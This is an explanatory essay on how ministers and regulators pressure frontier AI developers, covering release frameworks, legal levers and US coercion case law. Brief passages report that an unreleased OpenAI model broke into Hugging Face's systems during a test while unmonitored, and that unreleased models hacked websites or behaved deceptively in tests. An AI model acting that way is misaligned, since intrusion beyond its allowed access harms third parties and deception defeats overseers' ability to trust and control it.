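# Ministers and AI companies: legitimate governance and political pressure

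## Who decides on investment and release, and how officials weigh in

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. These companies decide where to put their data centres, when to release a model, and what the model will refuse to do. Governments have a stake in these decisions because data centres bring investment and use a lot of electricity, and new models can help both hospitals and hackers. So ministers and other senior officials make requests, complain, bargain and sometimes issue orders, often outside any formal lawmaking process.

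Some contact between officials and AI companies is part of what people elect governments to do, but some of it involves an official using public power for private or party ends. Telling the two apart starts with understanding how the companies make decisions, because pressure has to reach someone who can approve them.

### How a company decides

Building a data centre, which houses specialised chips, is a capital investment, much like building a factory. Executives propose a site, a budget and a set of partners. The board usually has to approve spending on that scale, though companies publish little about who signs off internally. Lenders or a cloud company often put up part of the money. Public bodies control planning permission and often have a say over the grid connection. Most of the argument is about money, including the price of power, how soon it will arrive, taxes and whether there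 will be enough customers. A minister who wants to revive a stalled project, as happened with a data centre in the UK, has to dispute the company's figures or change them.

AI companies publish much more about releases, meaning decisions to let outsiders use a model. The main document is the safety framework. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an internal policy that sets the company's precautions according to a model's risks. Its core rule is that if tests show a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the company must have particular safeguards in place before releasing it.

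Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff put a model through automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in one of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. High means the model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while Critical means there is a meaningful risk that it opens a new route with no ready precedent. If the model has reached either level, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the measures against each way the harm could happen and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

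The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and any deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must also approve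 the report when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision, meaning that Anthropic argues its own models add little to the danger other developers' systems already pose. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, this kind of reporting lets Anthropic signal that it finds the industry's overall risk unacceptably high even while it proceeds.

These documents started as voluntary promises, but parts of them are now subject to law. OpenAI wrote a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to document why it considers that risk acceptable.

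GPT-6 Astra went through the process in under a month, at least in public. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later the company said it was rewriting the framework. By then another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had also paused about two weeks of training, suspended its largest run, and made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold because, with the right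 tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later the company released Astra with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. A model rated Critical can therefore still be released, but it needs stronger safeguards.

The rules also change quickly. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and another followed in July. In one of these versions, the company made explicit that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, whether or not the policy requires it. Anyone who later investigates whether an official's phone call changed a decision therefore needs the version in force at the time.

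### Four forms of official action

Officials can act on these decisions in four ways, in rising order of legal force.

1. A request, which the company may decline. The UK government under Rishi Sunak secured an agreement for its AI Safety Institute to test models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before launch, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development*.
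2. Public criticism, which puts a company's reputation at stake. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the public and democracy had to assert power "rather than leave it to the tech bros and oligarchs", as Koopman reported in *AI minister hints at Budget measures as UK weighs tougher tech rules* (2026).
3. A condition attached to a benefit, which the company can avoid by giving up the benefit. In June 2026 the US General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, was considering privacy and security standards for AI companies that want government contracts, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).
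4. A legal order, which the company must obey or challenge. That same month US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic by letter, and the company withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

Ranking official interventions by legal force can give a quite different order from ranking them by practical force. A company has more reason to comply with a polite request from an official who signs export licences than with the same request from a junior minister who has nothing to grant or withhold. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on free expression and privacy, warns that governments can "jawbone" AI providers, or press them informally, by threatening regulatory action or withholding benefits. Criticism can work the same way, because a company's lawyers can connect it to powers the government is considering even if nobody mentions them. When Narayan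 spoke of tech bros, ministers were considering mandatory reporting of serious incidents and stronger powers to test advanced models before release, as Koopman noted in the same article.

### Which way the pressure runs

Officials push AI companies in at least five directions, not only toward caution. They may want a company to invest more, as with the paused UK project. They may want a model released sooner because their own agencies or industries could use it, or later because nobody has tested it enough. They may want fewer safeguards, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company had put on military use, or more safeguards, usually after something has gone wrong.

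One government can push in several of these directions within a month. On 1 October 2026 PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that Narayan was looking for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". By 24 October a senior minister was warning that tech barons must not "let rip" with AI while the chancellor, John Healey, prepared a Budget to boost investment in it, as Hughes and Lloyd reported in *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* (2026). A government can want both more investment and firmer rules without contradiction, but a company with a building project and a model launch in the same country has to guess which the government cares about more, and whether giving way on one will reduce the pressure on the other.

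Axios reported that a week after imposing export controls on Anthropic, Lutnick was leading meetings around the G7 summit about expanding access to advanced models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that abruptly cutting foreign users off from America's best models showed that the government's decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind its own AI export programme.

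Demands for caution tend to get less scrutiny than demands for speed, and they shouldn't. A minister may call for a delay because a test has turned up a danger, but also because a domestic rival needs time to catch up, because the company has criticised the government, or because restraint looks responsible during a scandal. The letter to the company could be the same each time. In Washington, people familiar with the matter told Axios that Lutnick had been out of favour before the export-control order, and Axios judged that the episode had put him "back in the game". This suggests that officials can gain from demanding caution as well as from announcing a launch, though it is not evidence that the order lacked a basis in safety.

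Delaying a model's release can also reduce safety. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI is giving those who defend computer systems a brief advantage over attackers, and that they should use it to find and fix flaws. OpenAI sells these tools, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. But if the argument is even partly right, keeping a capable model from defenders leaves some flaws unfixed for longer.

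### What independence means

A safety decision is a developer's choice to release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model, or to limit its use, because of the harm it might do. Pressure can make that decision stricter or laxer, so a test of whether pressure has done damage can't depend on how strict the outcome was. It has to be based on the risk assessment behind the decision. The decision is independent if the same evidence would have led to the same risk assessment, whatever an official wanted for unrelated reasons.

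Suppose a company's safety panel finds that the safeguards on a new model are too weak. The next day, a minister calls to say that the prime minister would like to announce the launch at a summit that week. If the panel then finds the same safeguards sufficient without any new test, its decision is no longer independent. If the minister instead passes on intelligence that attackers already have an equivalent tool, and the panel changes its mind for that reason, its decision is still independent because it is based on new evidence. If the panel stands by its finding and the chief executive launches anyway, the launch may be reckless, but the assessment is still honest, and anyone who reads the file can see what the chief executive overrode.

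An official's wishes can legitimately affect the decision through the assessment of benefits. Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A government's need for the model can count as a benefit, though it doesn't make the model less dangerous.

An outsider could more easily spot a gap between the risk assessment and the deployment decision at OpenAI than at Anthropic. At OpenAI, one body assesses the risk and another person decides whether to deploy, so the written record would show any gap between them. At Anthropic, the same two executives decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. As a safeguard, staff experts draft the risk report, and the board and the trust receive it along with the internal feedback. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy,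 and a government customer's demands would probably surface in that review.

A company's safeguards are also vulnerable to arguments about rivals. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. It must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk. An official worried about foreign competition would naturally cite this provision when pressing the company to loosen its safeguards.

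The definition covers only officials. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, describes AI development through commercial, national and human lenses. Commercial interests can distort an assessment even when no minister is involved.

A lawful order can fit this definition. When a government forbids a release, the company can obey without changing its view of the risk. In June 2026 Anthropic complied with the export controls while it was still negotiating with the administration over lifting them. It would be corrupt for a company to then edit its risk report to agree with the order in the hope of better relations. If a company is ordered to supply a model it considers unsafe, it can likewise keep its finding on file, and responsibility for overriding that finding passes to the official who signed the order. An order also has a date, an author and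 a legal basis that a court can examine, all of which may be missing from a phone call.

### The case for and against ministers speaking out

Narayan's argument is about democratic accountability. Nobody elected the chief executive who accepts the remaining risk of a release, and much of that risk falls on people who never agreed to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes in its threshold for severe harm a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the victims need not be customers or shareholders. The Hugging Face breach was a small instance of the same problem, because OpenAI ran the test and another company's systems were damaged. Constantin reports that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped, and that OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

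Legislation is also slow. Britain has relied largely on existing regulators, and Axios described the US Congress as frozen on AI ahead of the midterm elections. Companies may release several generations of models before a minister who waits for a statute gets one.

The companies concede part of this. OpenAI urges governments to act quickly and to strengthen rules as capabilities grow. In the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It preferred that third parties govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. Both companies are asking for rules that would also bind their competitors, which is quite different from welcoming a call from a minister about one product.

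The objections are strongest when officials intervene over a single product. The first is favouritism. Axios described the Trump administration's approach as a series of company-specific interventions, in which firms end up "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy". The second is short-term thinking. Ministers work to the next Budget or election, and they and their advisers may have left before anyone knows whether a change they demanded was wise. By June 2026, one of the two main architects of the administration's AI agenda had stepped back from daily work, and the other was about to leave.

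The most serious objection is that officials who act informally often give no reasons. Axios found few published standards behind the American interventions and little guidance for companies. Without reasons, a company can't correct an official's mistake, its rivals can't tell whether the same rule applies to them, and voters can't judge whether the official was protecting them or acting on a grudge. Published reasons would also ease the other two problems, since favouritism is harder to defend in writing and a successor can check a written argument. Narayan's podcast remarks were vague, but they are less open to this objection than a private call to one chief executive about one launch, because they were public and anyone could answer them.

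## Choosing a lever: the powers governments hold over AI developers

An official who wants to influence an AI company with more than words needs a lever, meaning something that matters to the company and that the official can grant, withhold or order. Most of today's levers come from older laws on consumer protection, exports, defence production or planning, and legislators wrote very few of them with AI in mind. Each law sets out who may act, for what purpose, and who can overturn the result.

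### Laws written for AI

The European Commission has the widest AI-specific powers. The EU AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

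The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, describes how the powers escalate. The Commission can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or send in independent experts to do so. It can then ask the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious and well-evidenced systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request, or refuses to give information or access, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

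The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. Evaluators can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the computers that host the model. They can also have the provider switch off any logging that would show what they looked at. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and may see the file, though only its outside advisers may see the unredacted version. The EU's courts can cancel or change the fine.

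These powers belong to the Commission alone, so a national minister who dislikes a model can't use them directly. National authorities can ask the Commission to act where their own work requires it, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. A panel of 60 independent experts can send an alert by simple majority, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. An amending law of July 2026 made the office the sole supervisor of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

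Staffing may be the tighter limit on the EU AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The office began by sending AI labs requests about security, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, and such requests need far fewer staff than evaluations.

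The American state laws are much narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law lets an official block a release, but both let the attorney general punish a company for concealing a risk or breaking its own published rules.

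### Online safety law

Online safety law applies to what a product shows people, whatever model produced it. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the independent regulator Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It must first issue provisional findings and hear the company's reply, and the company can appeal to a tribunal. Ofcom needs a court order to have a service blocked. As passed, the Act covers search engines and services where users share content with each other, so a standalone chatbot may fall partly outside it.

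The EU's equivalent is the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces against the largest platforms. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over its Grok tool after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A regulator can use these laws to make a company change a feature or remove material, but they are poorly suited to finding out whether an unreleased model can hack a power station.

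### An old consumer law and the 2026 subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is applying a much older power to AI safety. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. A company could be acting deceptively if it advertised safeguards it wasn't running, and unfairly if its agents damaged customers' accounts.

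The FTC opened its investigation in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). By then the companies had disclosed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but didn't name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

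Neither company immediately answered CBS's request for comment in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Anthropic gave its view in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it made public on the day of the testimony demands. It told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026), it also said its positions on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list almost every conceivable threat in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence that the FTC has singled Anthropic out.

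An FTC civil investigative demand has to state what conduct the agency is investigating and under which law. The recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand, and if the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce it. The agency can't license AI models, but it can sue a developer or reach a settlement that binds the developer for years and could require new safeguards.

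Consumer law gives developers a reason to publish fewer detailed safety promises, because investigators can check each one against the developer's conduct. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests models for the companies. Some developers may tell outside testers less if they expect everything they share to reach the government.

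Competition law gives the FTC and the Justice Department another source of power over AI developers. Anthropic's prospectus lists its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom as possible subjects of antitrust scrutiny. An antitrust case would be about market power, but it would also give the company an extra reason to stay on good terms with the government.

### Buying, exporting and defence production

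A government that buys AI can write conditions into the contract. In 2026 the US government proposed terms that would let it use any AI tool it buys as it chooses, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). In principle, the supplier can refuse and lose the sale, and a disappointed bidder can challenge an award. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the Pentagon went further with Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk, and that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

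Export control can work much faster. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before technology goes abroad or to a foreign person inside the United States. The department can impose that requirement on a single company with an "is informed" letter. Its June letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users. This was the first time the department had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this use. Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the ordinary rules on judicial review, though companies can still bring constitutional claims.

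The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, when Washington needed factories to supply the Korean War. It gives the president several powers that could apply to AI companies:

- The president can require a company to accept government orders that national defence needs and to fill them before other customers' orders. A department could use this to get computing power or access to a model ahead of commercial buyers.
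- The president can offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production, which makes the Act a tool for encouraging investment as well.
- The government can collect information from industry. President Biden relied on this in 2023 to make developers report safety test results.
- Competitors can make voluntary agreements under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust claims.

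The Act is poorly suited to holding back a model's release. Before using the priority power to control a product's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the product is scarce and essential to defence. The text also leaves open whether an order could force a developer to supply its model without the usual safeguards, since that version might count as a new product rather than the company's existing one. Republicans and industry saw Biden's use of the Act as an overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. By July 2026, President Trump had not invoked it for AI. Congress renews most of these powers for limited periods, so anyone who receives an order should first check that the power behind it is still in force.

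### Land, power and money

In England, a local council normally decides a planning application for a data centre, but a minister can "call in" the application and decide it instead. The minister must give reasons that relate to planning, and opponents can challenge the decision in the High Court. Network operators handle grid connections under licences that the energy regulator, Ofgem, oversees. Public bodies that grant subsidies must follow the Subsidy Control Act 2022 and publish the larger awards, and competitors can ask a tribunal to review them.

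None of these laws lets a minister decide whether a model is safe enough to release. But a company that has already bought the land can lose a lot of money if the project is delayed, so an official who can delay it can influence company decisions that have nothing to do with planning.

### Testing by agreement

Government testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine models under voluntary agreements with developers. Each agreement sets what the testers can see and whether anyone may publish the results. A company can end its agreement, and because the testing body issues no orders, courts have little to review.

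Voluntary agreements are often the best way to get technical evidence before a release, provided companies can refuse without penalty. HSF Kramer doubts that they can under the voluntary American framework for pre-release access, because a company that stays out has to worry about sudden export controls. Axios reported that the White House says it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release its GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the talks with the government "a very productive process".

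### The levers compared

The table covers legal powers only.

| Lever | Legal source | Who may use it | What it can reach | Notice and reasons | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Articles 88–93 and 101 | European Commission, through the AI Office | Release, safeguards, documents | At least 21 days to answer findings before a fine; urgent measures can come sooner | EU courts |
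| State frontier laws | California and New York statutes | State attorneys general | Published safety rules, incident reports | A civil complaint setting out the violation | State courts |
| Online safety law | UK Online Safety Act; EU Digital Services Act | Ofcom; European Commission | Content and product features | Provisional findings, then a chance to reply | UK tribunal; EU courts |
| Consumer investigation | FTC Act, section 5 | FTC | Marketing claims, safeguards, product design | Written demand stating the suspected conduct | FTC itself, then federal courts |
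| Competition investigation | US antitrust law | FTC, Justice Department | Mergers, partnerships, supply deals | Written demands; a complaint before any penalty | Federal courts |
| Procurement | Purchasing rules and the contract | The buying agency | The government's own use | Terms in the tender or contract | US audit office, federal courts |
| Export control | Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Department | Foreign access; sometimes the whole release | A letter, with no hearing beforehand | Federal courts, on limited grounds |
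| Defense Production Act | Statute of 1950 | President and delegated departments | Supply, investment, information | A written order or rule | Federal courts |
| Planning (England) | Planning acts | Councils; ministers after a call-in | Investment at one site | Public process and written reasons | High Court |
| Grid connection (Britain) | Electricity law and licences | Network operators, under Ofgem | Timing and cost of investment | Connection offer with terms | Ofgem, then courts |
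| Subsidy (UK) | Subsidy Control Act | Ministers and other public bodies | Investment | Public record of larger awards | Competition Appeal Tribunal |
| Voluntary testing | The agreement itself | AI Security Institute, CAISI | Access before release | Whatever the parties agree | Usually nobody |

### Minister or regulator

A minister and a regulator could often act on the same problem. Ministers answer to voters, see intelligence that a consumer agency never will, and can weigh a model's dangers against its value to hospitals or the army. How much risk a country should accept is a political question, and a regulator has no special authority to settle it.

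Favouritism and short-term thinking are most likely when a minister decides an individual case, because the minister may also be seeking investment from the company. An arm's-length regulator works from a statute and must treat similar companies alike, and its staff usually stay long enough to learn the subject. It can also be slow, too close to the industry, or short of people who understand the models. Axios cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the administration's AI plan, against an operating budget of $15 million. A regulator so underfunded depends heavily on the companies for evidence, even if it is independent of ministers.

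Bodies called regulators vary in how independent they are. Useful tests are who can dismiss the decision maker, who chooses the cases, and whether the decision maker also has to bring in investment. The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, whose members are political appointees who also run industrial policy. The attorneys general of California and New York are elected. The FTC is formally separate from the White House, but President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, now co-chairs the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. A company dealing with the FTC can't easily tell whether Ferguson is acting as a law enforcer or as a member of the president's team.

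Ministers should make the general rules and publish their priorities, and a regulator should apply the rules to particular companies. Britain's Online Safety Act comes fairly close to this. The government can set strategic priorities for Ofcom, but Ofcom decides whom to investigate. The exception should be an imminent danger that only secret intelligence reveals. Even then, the minister should sign the order, so that one identifiable person answers for it, and give it an expiry date.

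### Narrow and slow, or broad and fast

A narrow power defines what the company has to prove and limits what the official can demand. It usually comes with a hearing, which takes time. A broad power such as export control can stop a dangerous model the same afternoon, but it can also stop much else. When Commerce imposed export controls, Anthropic could not separate foreign users of Fable 5 from American ones, so it disabled access for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In the meantime, Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government, alleging that the order had cut off its Canadian teams and hurt its business.

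American officials turn to broad powers partly because they lack a suitable narrow one. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a US system for approving models before release would need new legislation from Congress. They think courts would probably accept such a system, but warn that the usual rulemaking process may be too slow for AI.

But much of the delay comes from work that governments could do in advance. A source told Axios that the export controls might have been avoided if government and industry had already agreed how to grade the severity of jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The EU has tried to make a narrow law work quickly. Its implementing act lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case, if the matter is urgent and there is evidence of an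 apparent breach of the AI Act.

Governments should choose a power based on how soon the harm could happen and whether anyone could undo it. If attackers may copy a model's weights tonight, a hearing next month would come too late. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a regulator can usually take a few weeks to order a correction. When officials need to act immediately, they should use a fast power to preserve the status quo, then move the dispute to a procedure where the company can see the evidence and answer it.

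### Using a power for something else

Officials most often go wrong by using a power that lawmakers granted for one purpose to get something else. Suppose a minister has to decide whether to approve a company's data centre, and an adviser tells the company that permission would be easier to get if its new model launched in time for a summit. The minister may lawfully decide the planning application, and may also ask for the launch. Linking the two makes planning permission a reward for releasing the model, which gives the company an incentive to judge its safeguards adequate.

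Courts have long recognised that officials can use a power for the wrong purpose. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), Britain's highest court held that a minister must use a statutory discretion to promote the purposes of the Act that grants it. EU courts can annul a decision for "misuse of powers". In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court sent back the commerce secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the census because his official reason didn't match the evidence of how he had made the decision. These cases are hard to win, since officials rarely write down an improper motive and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

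Several signs can reveal the error earlier, while the company is still deciding how to answer:

- The official can't name the statute, or names one that doesn't allow the thing requested.
- The demand wouldn't fix the stated problem. A privacy investigation that ends with a promise to build a data centre is an obvious case.
- Comparable companies did the same thing and heard nothing.
- The official offers to drop the matter in return for an unrelated concession, or wants the concession kept out of the written settlement.
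- The timing follows a political quarrel or an announcement more closely than it follows new evidence of harm.

The FTC investigation shows why one sign alone proves little. The documents the agency demanded fit the law fairly well, since an investigator would need marketing claims and incident records to test for deception. The timing is more ambiguous. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the agency confirmed the probe one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. The agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic on the day the company pitched its shares. But the probe had begun that summer, and the incidents were real. Curi read the focus on Anthropic as apparent confirmation of the company's warning about disproportionate scrutiny, yet OpenAI also received a subpoena, and the FTC says people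 at other companies must testify too. The terms of any settlement will be better evidence, because requiring accurate safety claims and working safeguards would fit the FTC's purpose, but requiring a company to stop criticising the administration's AI policy would not.

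## Telling persuasion from coercion: the legal tests

When an official pressures a company through a phone call or an open letter, the company has no order to appeal. American judges have dealt with such informal pressure mostly in free speech cases. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting speech, so courts have had to decide when an informal request becomes a restriction. Their tests cover only some of the pressure on AI companies but are unusually detailed. British and European courts draw a similar line by asking why an official used a power.

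### Three Supreme Court cases

The doctrine starts with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission couldn't ban anything, so it sent distributors lists of titles it considered "objectionable", thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices. It stopped filling orders for the listed titles and collected unsold copies from the shops. A police officer usually visited soon after a notice arrived to ask what the wholesaler had done.

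The state argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. The Court replied that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It objected mainly that Rhode Island had achieved the effect of a ban without the safeguards of a criminal trial. The commission gave publishers no notice or hearing, and it never explained what "objectionable" meant. But the Court did not rule out private consultations in which law enforcement officers help a company obey a valid law.

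Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that these were substantial businesses with competent lawyers, and that any of them could have sued, or refused and waited for a prosecution. AI companies have far more lawyers than a Rhode Island book wholesaler, so his argument seems to apply even better to them, although good lawyers also tell a company how much a fight with the government would cost.

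In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to a regulator. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers, including some that did business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's of London after a 2018 school shooting and brought up breaches of insurance law unrelated to the NRA. She allegedly told them her department would be less interested in those breaches if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Weeks later she sent letters urging insurers and banks to review the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's cut its ties and later paid a $5 million fine.

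The justices unanimously held that the NRA had stated a valid claim. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticise a group as forcefully as they like, but may not use state power to punish or suppress its views (FindLaw, 2024). The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook a violation can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute one. Vullo could enforce New York law against the NRA's insurance programmes, which had broken it, but not as a way of silencing the NRA.

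The case was at an early stage, so the justices had to assume the NRA's allegations were true. In July 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier law clearly forbade what they did. According to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025), the judges thought the link between enforcement against the insurers and harm to the NRA's speech was too weak. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case again in February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). The NRA won an important precedent but no damages from Vullo.

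The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) struggled to prove that government pressure had changed anything. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to act against posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that none of them had standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court order could fix. Each plaintiff needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it.

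Most of the plaintiffs couldn't link the restrictions on their posts to government pressure. Three doctors complained about restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn, but pointed only to White House messages to Facebook. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the best evidence, yet Facebook had begun restricting her posts before almost all of its contact with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to passages of the opinion in Techdirt's *Supreme Court Sees Through The Nonsense, Rejects Lower Courts’ Rulings*, Facebook announced a broader COVID policy before White House officials began communicating with it, and platforms sometimes told officials that a flagged post broke no rule. The majority accepted that officials had played a part in some of the platforms' decisions, but found no good evidence of which ones.

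The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure, but the contacts had mostly died down by the time Hines sued in 2022. The Court reasoned that platforms were free to keep enforcing their policies, even those they had first adopted under coercion. Similarly, if an AI company drops a safeguard under pressure and the official then stops pressing, an order against the official won't bring the safeguard back.

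The majority expressed no view on where coercion begins. The case ended in March 2026 with a settlement that bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency from coercing social media companies to remove content, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026). The settlement does not cover the parts of government that issue export licences or award Pentagon contracts.

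### The four factors and how to prove them

The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists four factors that several federal appeals courts weigh: tone, regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. No single factor decides a case. In *Vullo* the justices called the factors "helpful guideposts", and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to warn lower courts against treating them as a formula.

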